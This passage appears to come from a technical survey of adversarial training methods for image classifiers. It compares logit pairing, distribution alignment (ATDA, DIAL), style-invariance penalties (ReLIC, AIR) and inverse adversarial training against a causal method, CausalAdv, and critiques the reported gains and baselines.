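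## Distribution alignment without a causal graph

Several methods align a network's behaviour on natural and adversarial images without a causal argument, so their losses are the obvious comparison for CausalAdv. Adversarial logit pairing compares the logits of each image with those of its perturbed copy. Adversarial training with domain adaptation (ATDA) compares the means and covariances of the logits over batches. Domain-invariant adversarial learning (DIAL) trains the network to produce features from which a second classifier can't distinguish natural from adversarial images.

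### Pairing each image with its perturbed copy

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added one term to adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\; J(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|u(x_i)-u(x_i')\big\|_2^2$$

Here u(x) is the vector of logits for image x, x′ is the adversarial copy and m is the number of images in the batch. J is the cross-entropy on an equal mix of natural and adversarial images, so setting λ to zero gives the matched baseline. Kannan and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training trains a network to label a perturbed cat as a cat, but gives it no signal that the image shows the same cat as the original. Matching the logits should make the network rely on meaningful features, such as the position of the ears, and ignore spurious ones. The causal papers justify their losses with much the same argument, but add a causal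 graph.

The pairing term would guarantee robustness if it were small enough for every allowed perturbation. Suppose the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit by at least g on the natural image. An attack must then move the logits by a squared distance of at least g²/2 to change the prediction. If g is 4, for example, the prediction can't change while the squared distance is below 8. But training measures this distance only for the perturbation its own attack finds, and another allowed perturbation may move the logits further.

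Pairing raised accuracy under PGD from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it raised accuracy under PGD from 44.4% to 46.9% but lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. The ImageNet result drew attention. On this collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy under attack rose from 3.9% to 27.9% with ε = 16/255. The ImageNet attacks were targeted, meaning each was aimed at a particular wrong class, and ran for at most ten steps.

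In hindsight, one of the paper's controls, clean logit pairing, looks like a warning. It matches the logits of two randomly chosen natural images, which usually belong to different classes. This gives the network no information about adversarial perturbations, yet it reached 39.1% on SVHN, only five points below adversarial training. Logit squeezing, an even simpler penalty on the size of the logits, reached 86.4% on MNIST. Kannan and colleagues were surprised by how well clean pairing worked and recommended it as a defence that needs little compute.

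### How the ImageNet result fell apart

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from the code's default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy substantially. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced its target class on 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack lowered accuracy to 0.1%. A normally trained network also had roughly 0% accuracy at this perturbation budget, so pairing had slowed the attack without making the network more robust.

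Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual test images. In some plots, the paired network had a lower loss than the normal network close to the image, and its loss surface was "bumpier". An attack with few steps can get stuck at a small local peak on such a surface, which is another form of gradient masking.

This does not quite refute the 27.9%. Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom's group privately that the published figures came from other, unreleased models. The released model had also learned to classify from natural images only, whereas the paper mainly recommends adding pairing to adversarial training. To fill this gap, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained networks with and without the pairing term and searched for the PGD settings that lowered accuracy the most. The strongest attack used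 200 steps and 10,000 random starting points per image on MNIST, and 400 steps and 100 starting points on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budgets were 76.5/255 and 16/255 respectively, and all figures are accuracies in percent.

| Training method | MNIST, default PGD | MNIST, strongest PGD | CIFAR-10, default PGD | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
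| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 5.0 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| Half adversarial images | 95.6 | 88.2 | 18.6 | 7.3 |
| Half adversarial images, with pairing | 97.2 | 89.9 | 21.8 | 10.5 |
| All adversarial images | 95.2 | 88.0 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| All adversarial images, with pairing | 96.6 | 85.7 | 19.0 | 6.4 |

The versions of logit pairing that need less compute gave almost no real robustness. The results for adversarial logit pairing are less clear. When half of the training images were adversarial, the gain held under the strongest attack, although clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 3.4 points. When all of them were adversarial, pairing raised accuracy under default PGD on both datasets but lowered it under the strongest attack. Mosbach and colleagues tested on 1,000 images, which gives each accuracy a sampling error of about one point, so only the three-point gain on CIFAR-10 is much larger than this error.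 They concluded that pairing may help a little, but far less than Kannan and colleagues had reported, and that even this gain could come from a distorted loss surface.

The pairing term falls whenever the attack used in training changes the logits less. Real robustness lowers the term, but a loss surface that is flat or bumpy near the image lowers it too. Gradient-free attacks don't always reveal the difference. On MNIST, the logit-squeezing network kept 54.1% accuracy under SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, but only 5.0% under PGD with many restarts.

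Alignment can survive strong attacks if training searches harder for violations. TRADES aligns the same pairs, but its attack looks for the perturbation that maximizes the alignment term, and most of its reported robustness held up under AutoAttack. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) applies the same idea to logits, penalizing the largest distance an attack can find. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) replaces the KL divergence in TRADES with squared error and reports better clean accuracy, better accuracy under AutoAttack, or both, so using squared error does not by itself make alignment fail under strong attacks.

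### Matching whole distributions

ATDA and DIAL treat adversarial images as a second domain. In domain adaptation, a classifier learns from labelled data in one distribution and has to work on another, where labels are usually missing. The theory rests on a bound by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, which Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) review in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. For a classifier h from a family H, with error R_nat on natural images and R_adv on adversarial ones, and leaving out the terms for finite samples, it says

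$$R_{\text{adv}}(h) \;\le\; R_{\text{nat}}(h) + d + R^*$$

The divergence d is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees on natural images and how often it disagrees on adversarial ones. R*, the best joint error, is the smallest value of R_nat + R_adv that any single classifier in H achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest joint error. On adversarial images, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on adversarial images is at most d higher than on natural images, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the three terms.

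The bound suggests training for low error on natural images while making the two feature distributions hard to tell apart. But the features also determine R*, and matching the distributions can increase R*.

Suppose there are equal numbers of horses and zebras, and the representation Z is a single number. Natural horses have Z = 0 and natural zebras have Z = 1. An attacker perturbs the images so that horses get Z = 1 and zebras get Z = 0. In both the natural and adversarial sets, half the images have Z = 0 and half have Z = 1, so the distributions match and d is zero. A classifier that predicts "zebra" when Z = 1 is right about every natural image and wrong about every adversarial one. No other classifier based on Z does better across the two sets, because any gain on one is an equal loss on the other, so R* is 1. A loss that compares only overall distributions therefore has the same value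 for an attack that fools the network on every image as for one that changes nothing.

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which alignment itself causes the failure. Points in the first domain are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with class 1 in the right half. Points in the second are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with class 1 in the left half. A classifier that assigns class 1 to everything between −½ and 3/2 makes no mistakes in either domain. Shifting both domains onto the interval from 0 to 1 aligns them exactly but puts class 1 in opposite halves, so any classifier's error rates on the two shifted domains add up to 1. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) shows the same failure, which it calls label flipping, on datasets designed to produce it.

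Comparing the distributions within each class reveals the mismatch, because natural horses have an average Z of 0 and adversarial horses an average of 1. Pairing each image with its own copy also reveals it, since every image has moved a distance of 1, which makes the average squared distance 1 as well. Pairing is stricter than matching within classes because it also penalizes one horse taking on another horse's features, even though this does not harm classification.

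In adversarial training, each perturbed image keeps the label of its original, so a cross-entropy loss on adversarial images also rules out the swap. CausalAdv, ATDA and DIAL all include such a loss. Having the labels also gives less reason to use Ben-David's bound. The bound is useful when nobody can measure the error in the new domain, but adversarial training measures that error on every batch and reduces it directly. An extra term for d therefore needs some other benefit to justify it, such as better accuracy on test images or against attacks not seen in training.

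### Matching means and covariances

Song, He and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*, had such a reason. They wanted to train with FGSM because it is cheap, and hoped that alignment would carry the robustness over to stronger attacks. Their loss for k classes is

$$L_{\text{nat}} + L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\Big(\tfrac{1}{k^2}\|\Sigma-\Sigma'\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{k}\|\mu-\mu'\|_1 + L_{\text{margin}}\Big)$$

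The first two terms are the cross-entropy on natural and adversarial images. μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the logits over the natural images in a batch, μ′ and Σ′ are the same for the adversarial images, and the double bars denote the sum of absolute values. Equal means and covariances imply equal distributions only if the logits are Gaussian, as Song and colleagues assume. They acknowledge that even perfect alignment would not guarantee that images of the same class have logits close together. The margin term therefore pulls each image's logits towards a centre for its class, shared by natural and adversarial images, and away from the other classes' centres.

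The baseline uses the same two cross-entropy losses without the terms in brackets. On CIFAR-10, with half the usual budget (ε = 4/255), the extra terms raised accuracy under PGD from 49.5% to 58.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.2% to 84.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, the FGSM-trained baseline scored 88.8% under FGSM but 7.4% under PGD. With alignment, accuracy under PGD was 68.6%, and the distance between the mean logits of natural and PGD images fell from 2.909 to 0.019.

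Much of that improvement makes up for a weak training attack. When Song and colleagues trained with PGD, the alignment terms lowered accuracy under PGD on Fashion-MNIST from 76.5% to 75.5%. They still raised it on CIFAR-10, from 53.0% to 60.2% with no loss of clean accuracy, and on CIFAR-100, from 24.0% to 30.9%. Training on SVHN failed with or without the alignment terms.

A seven-point gain is far more than CausalAdv achieved, but it comes from small networks that Song and colleagues tuned only enough to make them work. *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (Levi, Attias and Kontorovich, 2021) later compared ATDA with other methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, just under 8/255. ATDA reached 76.91% clean accuracy and 40.08% under AutoAttack, while PGD training, the standard defence it was supposed to improve, reached 85.10% and 51.52%. The alignment terms may not be the cause of this eleven-point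 deficit in robustness, because Levi and colleagues did not test ATDA without them.

### Fooling a domain classifier

DIAL, Levi and colleagues' own method, avoids choosing which statistics to match. It attaches a domain classifier D to the representation and trains it to output 0 for natural images and 1 for adversarial ones. The rest of the network minimizes

$$L\big(f(x),y\big) + \lambda L_{\text{rob}} - r\Big(L\big(D(Z),0\big)+L\big(D(Z'),1\big)\Big)$$

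where Z and Z′ are the representations of the natural and the adversarial image. The minus sign rewards the network for making D fail. A gradient reversal layer handles both aims in one backward pass: D receives the normal gradient and improves, while the earlier layers receive it with the sign flipped and learn to hide the difference. The weight r starts small and grows during training.

L_rob comes in two forms. In DIAL-KL it is the KL divergence between predictions on the natural and adversarial image, so setting r to zero gives TRADES, which already aligns each pair's predictions. DIAL-KL therefore tests whether aligning overall feature distributions adds anything to that. These are the results under AutoAttack, in percent:

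| Dataset | Clean, TRADES | Clean, DIAL-KL | AutoAttack, TRADES | AutoAttack, DIAL-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.92 | 85.25 | 53.08 | 53.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.24 | 58.47 | 24.92 | 25.87 |
| SVHN | 90.35 | 90.66 | 49.5 | 51.00 |

The gains are 0.7 to 1.5 points, with no loss of clean accuracy and a standard deviation between runs below 0.2 points. Levi and colleagues highlight a larger gain of 5.75 points on SVHN, but this is relative to PGD training, and TRADES alone accounts for 4.25 of those points.

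Even the 0.7-point gain on CIFAR-10 may not be measured against a matched baseline, because the TRADES figures are identical to those for the released TRADES model. If Levi and colleagues used that model without retraining it, differences in training settings could explain a gain of this size.

DIAL-CE uses the cross-entropy on adversarial images as L_rob. The method reached 89.59% clean accuracy, 4.5 points above PGD training, and 49.85% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.7 points below PGD training. Part of these differences comes from the loss on natural images, which PGD training lacks. Compared with a control that keeps this loss but sets r to zero, the domain classifier added 1.8 points of clean accuracy and 2.5 points under 20-step PGD. Levi and colleagues give no AutoAttack result for this control.

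Of these methods, DIAL-KL is the closest comparison to CausalAdv-T, because both add a second classifier to TRADES and both papers used a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10. CausalAdv-T scored 0.3 points higher than DIAL-KL under AutoAttack. It improved on its own TRADES baseline by 1.6 points, compared with 0.7 for DIAL-KL, but its baseline was 0.6 points weaker. A 0.3-point difference between separately trained networks is little reason to prefer the loss with the causal graph.

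### Protecting clean accuracy

Alignment often lowers clean accuracy, partly because it changes the natural image's representation, Z, as well as the corrupted image's, Z′. The squared distance between them has equal and opposite gradients with respect to the two, so minimizing it pulls Z towards Z′ as strongly as it pulls Z′ towards Z. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reports that this kind of alignment term can conflict with the classification loss. The paper uses a stop-gradient to treat Z as a constant, so that the alignment term moves only Z′.

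More recent papers loosen the alignment in other ways. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) finds that logit pairing makes networks more robust but clearly lowers clean accuracy, and proposes matching the relative sizes of the logits instead of their exact values. *D2R* (2025) aligns the adversarial outputs with a separate guide model's outputs on natural images, using both squared error and KL divergence. *Robust Alignment* (2026) traces the loss of accuracy to a mismatch between input features and the network's internal representation, especially for images near the decision boundary, and trains the network to reduce that mismatch.

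## Penalizing changes in representation when style is changed

Alignment terms compare a natural image with its attacked copy, whereas a style-invariance penalty compares two versions of an image that differ in style. The penalty grows if the network's representation or prediction differs between the two versions. This approach fits the content–style graph more closely than CausalAdv's style head does, because it changes style directly instead of estimating it.

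### Augmentation as an intervention on style

Researchers can't set the style of a photograph directly, so they usually use data augmentation, which alters training images with random crops, flips, colour shifts or blurring. An alteration that leaves content unchanged amounts to an intervention on style, S. In the graph, style has no effect on the label, so P(Y|C) is the same for every value of S. A representation that captures content should therefore support the same prediction under every such augmentation.

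The condition about content is strong. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (2020) points out that designing augmentations that act only on features the label does not influence takes prior knowledge. Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* that the choice of augmentations implicitly defines what counts as style. Random colour shifts, for example, make colour part of style. This suits a classifier that distinguishes horses from zebras, but it would discard the colour information needed to distinguish ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

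### Contrastive learning and the ReLIC penalty

Mitrovic and colleagues built their penalty, ReLIC, for contrastive learning, which trains a network on unlabelled images. The network sees two augmented views of each image in a batch and has to work out which views belong together. In effect, every image is its own class, and its index in the dataset serves as a proxy label, Y^R. For augmentations a and b, the probability that view a of image i belongs with view b of image j is

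$$p^{a,b}(j\,|\,x_i) = \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(x_i^a, x_j^b)/t\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(x_i^a, x_k^b)/t\big)}$$

Here sim measures how similar the network's representations of two images are, and the temperature t controls how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in similarity. The contrastive loss is the cross-entropy for the correct match, −log p(i|x_i). ReLIC adds a KL divergence between the probabilities under two different pairs of augmentations:

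$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{a,b}(\cdot\,|\,x_i)\,\|\,p^{c,d}(\cdot\,|\,x_i)\big)$$

The KL divergence penalizes changes that the contrastive loss ignores. Suppose a batch contains a dog, a wolf and a car, and the network matches the dog to these three with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 under one pair of augmentations and 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 under another. The contrastive loss is 0.357 both times because it depends only on the probability of the correct match. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.069 because the probabilities for the wolf and the car have changed.

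Mitrovic and colleagues justify training on proxy labels on the grounds that they refine the real ones, meaning they divide the same images more finely, as breeds refine "dog" and "cat". They prove that if a representation's predictions of the proxy label are invariant to style, its predictions of any coarser label are too. But invariance doesn't make those predictions accurate. A network that gives every image the same representation is perfectly invariant, so the contrastive loss is needed to give different images different representations.

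A linear classifier trained on ReLIC's representation reached 70.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR, a standard contrastive method. ReLIC also made fewer errors on corrupted images, but Mitrovic and colleagues did not test it against adversarial attacks.

### Adding an attack

Adversarial contrastive learning (ACL) applies adversarial training to unlabelled images. Because there are no labels to define a wrong class, PGD perturbs the views within the budget to increase the contrastive loss. The network then trains on the contrastive losses of both natural and attacked views. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023) improved ACL in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*. Their method, DynACL, starts with strong augmentations, then gradually weakens them and shifts weight to the attacked views during training.

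In *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extend the causal graph to cover the attack. The part with content, style and the real label is the same as in CausalAdv. The image X leads to the proxy label directly, and also by an extra path through the attacked image:

X → X′ → Y^R, with θ → X′

Xu and colleagues then write P(Y^R|X) as the product P(Y^R|X′)P(X′|X) and require it to be the same under any two augmentations a and b:

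$$p^a(Y^R|X')\,p^a(X'|X) = p^b(Y^R|X')\,p^b(X'|X)$$

This is best read as a heuristic. The product rule assumes that X affects the proxy label only through X′, but their graph also has a direct arrow from X to Y^R. A correct version would also sum over all possible attacked images. Once the weights and the attack's starting point are fixed, X determines X′, so there is no probability P(X′|X) to estimate.

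Xu and colleagues estimate both factors from similarities. Let x_k be an original image, x_k^a its augmented view and x_k′^a the attacked version of that view. Then

$$P_a(k) = \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(x_k, x_k'^a)/t\big)}{\sum_m \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(x_m, x_m'^a)/t\big)}, \qquad Q_a(k) = \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(x_k'^a, x_k^a)/t\big)}{\sum_m \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(x_m'^a, x_m^a)/t\big)}$$

P_a stands for the first factor and Q_a for the second, with the original image x_k acting as a substitute for its content. Adversarial invariant regularization (AIR) is the penalty

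$$L_{\text{AIR}} = \sum_k P_a(k)\,Q_a(k)\,\log\frac{P_a(k)\,Q_a(k)}{P_b(k)\,Q_b(k)}$$

Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the penalty splits into two parts:

$$L_{\text{AIR}} = \sum_k Q_a(k)\,P_a(k)\log\frac{P_a(k)}{P_b(k)} + \sum_k P_a(k)\,Q_a(k)\log\frac{Q_a(k)}{Q_b(k)}$$

The first part concerns the similarity between the original image and the attacked view, and the second concerns the similarity between the augmented view and its attacked version.

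The full training loss is the ACL loss plus λ₁ times a standard penalty plus λ₂ times AIR. The standard penalty is the KL divergence between P_a and P_b, computed with natural views instead of attacked ones. It differs from ReLIC's penalty, although Xu and colleagues equate the two. ReLIC compares one image with every candidate match, whereas P_a compares how well each image in the batch matches its own view.

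Each training step takes a batch of 512 images, draws two augmentations, runs PGD on the resulting views with ε = 8/255, computes the losses and updates the weights. Training lasts 1,000 epochs. Labels are used only afterwards, to train a classifier on the representation.

### The penalty on a batch of two images

Take two images, a crop as augmentation a, a colour shift as augmentation b, and a temperature of 0.5. The similarities below are invented.

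| Quantity | Crop, image 1 | Crop, image 2 | Colour shift, image 1 | Colour shift, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, original and attacked view | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| P | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Similarity, augmented and attacked view | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Q | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product PQ | 0.534 | 0.072 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The penalty is 0.534 log(0.534/0.25) + 0.072 log(0.072/0.25) = 0.316, and its two parts contribute equally. Gradient descent can lower it by making the crop affect both images to the same degree.

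AIR penalizes only uneven changes in similarity across the batch, so it doesn't have to reduce the crop's effect. If all four similarities under the crop were 0.1, P and Q would be 0.5 for both images and the penalty would be zero, even though the crop leaves the attacked views much less similar to the natural images than the colour shift does. AIR relies on the contrastive loss to keep similarities high.

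The penalty can also be negative. Suppose the second pair of similarities under the crop were reversed, with 0.4 for image 1 and 0.9 for image 2. Both products would be 0.197 and the penalty would be −0.094, which is lower than for a perfectly invariant network. A KL divergence between probability distributions is never negative, but these products don't sum to one. Swapping the roles of the two augmentations gives a penalty of 0.120. Since training draws the augmentations at random, both orders are equally likely, and the average penalty is lowest when the products match.

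Even when the products match, P and Q can each differ between the two augmentations, although Xu and colleagues say AIR implicitly enforces that each stays the same. For example, if the crop gives P = (0.731, 0.269) and Q = (0.5, 0.5), and the colour shift swaps P and Q, the products are identical.

### Results with and without the penalty

Xu and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 and then trained a classifier in one of three ways. In two of them, they froze the representation and trained only a linear classifier, on natural images in one and adversarial images in the other. In the third, full adversarial finetuning, they updated the whole network. The table shows results in percent for DynACL with and without the two penalties. The STL-10 dataset has few labelled photographs and many unlabelled ones.

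| Dataset | Finetuning | AutoAttack, DynACL | AutoAttack, with AIR | Clean, DynACL | Clean, with AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Linear, natural | 45.05 | 45.17 | 75.39 | 78.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear, adversarial | 45.65 | 46.01 | 72.90 | 77.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | Full, adversarial | 50.52 | 50.60 | 81.86 | 82.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | Linear, natural | 19.31 | 20.45 | 45.67 | 46.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | Linear, adversarial | 20.30 | 21.23 | 43.58 | 45.63 |
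| CIFAR-100 | Full, adversarial | 24.70 | 25.34 | 57.22 | 57.44 |
| STL-10 | Linear, natural | 46.49 | 47.66 | 69.59 | 72.30 |
| STL-10 | Linear, adversarial | 47.69 | 48.89 | 67.65 | 71.60 |
| STL-10 | Full, adversarial | 45.64 | 48.10 | 72.14 | 73.10 |

AIR does better in every comparison, but its gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 are below 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues highlight the STL-10 result with natural linear finetuning, where robust accuracy rises by 1.2 points and clean accuracy by 2.7. They also highlight a rise from 65.60% to 66.75% on CIFAR-10 images at the highest severity of corruption, after full adversarial finetuning. Gradient masking probably does not explain the AutoAttack results, since the gradient-free Square Attack was weaker than the gradient-based attacks.

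The baselines are not fully matched. Xu and colleagues downloaded DynACL's published weights, which Luo and colleagues had trained with two additional techniques that Xu's own runs left out. Xu and colleagues repeated only the finetuning, three times per model, so the reported deviations don't show how much results vary between pretraining runs. Their clean accuracy for DynACL on CIFAR-10 with natural linear finetuning also looks low. Luo and colleagues had reported 77.41%, two points higher, which would cut AIR's gain from 2.7 points to 0.7.

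When Xu and colleagues moved networks from CIFAR-10 to STL-10 with adversarial linear finetuning, AIR raised robust accuracy by 2.1 points. The gain was 0.3 points with AutoLoRa, which sets the learning rate and other finetuning settings automatically. Much of AIR's advantage in the first test may therefore have come from settings that suited the baseline poorly.

An ablation on CIFAR-10, using plain ACL and natural linear finetuning, separates the effects of the two penalties. Each penalty has a weight of 0.5 when present.

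| Penalties added to ACL | AutoAttack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.39 | 78.27 |
| Standard only | 37.51 | 78.97 |
| Adversarial only | 38.70 | 79.96 |
| Both | 38.89 | 80.03 |

The standard penalty barely affects robust accuracy, and a weight of 1 lowers it slightly, to 37.04%. Nearly all of the gain comes from the adversarial penalty. The first row matches the result for the downloaded weights, so it is fairer to compare the second and fourth rows. By that comparison, the effect of the adversarial penalty is 1.4 points of robust accuracy and 1.1 points of clean accuracy.

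The product at the centre of the causal derivation hardly matters. Xu and colleagues also tried a plain sum of two KL divergences, one for P and one for Q, and reached 38.55%, against 38.70% for the adversarial penalty alone. This is surprising because the values of P and Q average 1/512 in a batch of 512, so the product formula as written gives a penalty hundreds of times smaller than the plain sum. Either the code rescales the penalty or its size makes little difference.

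It is also unclear whether the adversarial penalty works by making the network invariant to style. The penalty involves both the similarity between natural and attacked images and the comparison of two augmentations. A control could keep only the first by pulling each attacked view towards its natural version under a single augmentation. Xu and colleagues report no such control.

### From augmentations to pixel perturbations

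Crops and colour shifts are large, visible changes, unlike an attacker's perturbations, and invariance to one kind does not imply invariance to the other. Suppose Z is the weighted sum of pixel values from the earlier linear example, with every weight equal to 0.1. Flipping the image does not change Z, but an attack can still raise Z by 9.6.

The theory of augmentation has the same gap. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma et al., 2021) defines content as whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, and proves that contrastive learning can recover it under certain conditions. One condition is that a smooth, invertible function turns content and style into an image. All possible images then lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, and augmentation moves an image along this surface. An attacker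 can push the image off the surface, where the theorem does not constrain the representation.

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) tested networks trained without attacks. Seven were self-supervised networks that had learned to give similar representations to different views of an image. Averaged over a range of attacks, these seven lost between 46% and 57% of their ImageNet accuracy, while a network trained with labels lost 55%. Learning invariance to augmentations may help somewhat, but it can't replace adversarial training.

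Xu and colleagues argue formally that AIR's invariance carries over to attacks on the final classifier. Their argument assumes that the invariance holds for every perturbation within the budget, but training enforces it only for those that PGD finds. The same weakness made logit pairing fail. The link between style and pixel noise therefore comes from the attack used in training, which ACL already includes without the penalty.

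Luo and colleagues found that ACL became more robust when the style changes used in training were weaker. If invariance to style were the source of robustness, stronger changes should have helped, provided they preserved content. ACL's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 37.62% with the usual strong augmentations and 41.79% at half strength. DynACL, which weakens the augmentations to 5% of full strength by the end of training, reached 45.04%. Most of DynACL's advantage thus comes from removing style changes, and by the end of training there are few left for AIR to penalize apart from horizontal flips.

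Luo and colleagues give two reasons: strong augmentations make the training images less like the test images, and some destroy content. A tight crop of a black region is not an intervention on style alone, because it looks the same whether the photograph shows a cat or a bird. The network then has to tell apart views with no useful difference.

### Consistency regularization without a causal graph

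Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021) proposed a similar penalty for ordinary adversarial training with labels, in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*. They wanted to prevent robust overfitting and made no causal argument. Their loss attacks two augmented views of each image separately and penalizes differences between the resulting predictions:

$$\tfrac12\Big(L\big(f(x'^a),y\big)+L\big(f(x'^b),y\big)\Big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(\hat f(x'^a)\,\|\,\hat f(x'^b)\big)$$

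The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, is the average KL divergence from the two predictions to their midpoint, and f̂ is the classifier's prediction after dividing the logits by 0.5 to sharpen it. The augmentations come from AutoAugment, a varied set of image changes designed for ordinary training. These are the results on CIFAR-10 for a network similar to ResNet-18 at the end of training, under PGD with 100 steps:

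| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training with crops and flips | 84.57 | 44.86 |
| With AutoAugment | 85.41 | 55.18 |
| With AutoAugment, matching natural views | 88.01 | 53.11 |
| With AutoAugment, matching attacked views | 86.45 | 56.38 |

More varied augmentation accounts for 10.3 of the 11.5 points gained, and the consistency term adds the other 1.2. Part of the augmentation gain comes from avoiding robust overfitting, since the baseline's best checkpoint reached 52.67%. Even so, AutoAugment beat early stopping under this attack, whereas neither of the augmentations that Rice and colleagues tried had beaten early stopping.

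Under AutoAttack, augmentation and consistency together raised robust accuracy from 40.43% to 48.57% at the last checkpoint, but only from 47.63% to 49.05% at the best one. With TRADES as the base method, robust accuracy at the best checkpoint fell from 49.32% to 49.01%. On a WRN-34-10, robust accuracy at the best checkpoint rose by 2.8 points with PGD training and by 0.1 points with TRADES.

Tack and colleagues explain that matching attacked views helps because the class an attack leads to carries information about which classes the image resembles. In 77% of successful attacks, the network chose the class it had rated most likely among the wrong ones on the clean image. The consistency term makes this information agree across views. *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (2022) instead matches a network's predictions on attacked images to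 an ensemble teacher's predictions on clean ones.

AIR, which trains without labels, and consistency regularization, which trains with them, gave similar results. In Xu's ablation of AIR, matching natural views raised robust accuracy by 0.1 points, while a penalty on attacked views raised it by 1.4. In Tack's ablation of consistency regularization, matching natural views lowered robust accuracy by 2.1 points, while a penalty on attacked views raised it by 1.2. The causal account predicts that making a network ignore style on natural images should already help against attacks, but neither experiment supports this.

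## Subtracting background evidence from the training target

DHAT and HICAT, two methods from the same research group, change the training target, whereas style-invariance penalties only vary the style of the input. They treat the background of a photograph as style, estimate how much it contributed to the network's prediction, and subtract that contribution. The network then learns to give the corrected prediction on the attacked image. Both methods extend inverse adversarial training, which is not based on a causal argument.

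### Perturbing images to raise confidence

TRADES trains a network to make the same prediction on an attacked image as on the natural one, which backfires when the network gets the natural image wrong. If it gives a photograph of a horse a 40% chance of being a horse and a 60% chance of being a deer, the alignment term rewards it for seeing a deer in the attacked copy too. Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022), in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, take the target from an inverse adversarial example instead. This is an image x⁺ with a small perturbation that makes the network more confident in the correct class. To find it, they run PGD downhill:

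$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon^+}\Big(x^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_{\text{inv}}(x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The minus sign lowers the loss where an attack would raise it, and the budget ε⁺ is 4/255, half that of the attack. L_inv is cross-entropy plus a term that keeps the representation of x⁺ near that of the natural image and away from that of the attacked one. The network then minimizes

$$L\big(f(x'),y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x^+)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

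with λ = 3.5 on CIFAR-10. The full method, universal inverse adversarial training (UIAT), saves time by learning one perturbation for each class and adding it to every image of that class. In the last quarter of training, it also averages each target over successive epochs.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, UIAT reached 85.01% clean accuracy and 49.11% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.45% and 48.88% for TRADES. Its gain on this dataset was almost entirely in clean accuracy. UIAT was 2.6 points more robust than TRADES on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 points less robust on SVHN. The simplest version, which perturbs each image separately and omits both the averaging and the representation term, reached 48.33% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so more confident targets alone were not enough to beat TRADES on robustness.

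### Where the extra confidence comes from

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*, argue that much of this confidence comes from the background, which they compare to recognizing a sheep by the grass around it. They used Grad-CAM, which turns the gradients in a network's late layers into a heat map of the regions that raise a class's score. On a subset of ImageNet, they measured how much the heat maps overlapped with the foreground and background as the inverse perturbation grew. Overlap with the background rose more for the UIAT network than for one with ordinary adversarial training, and overlap with the foreground was no better.

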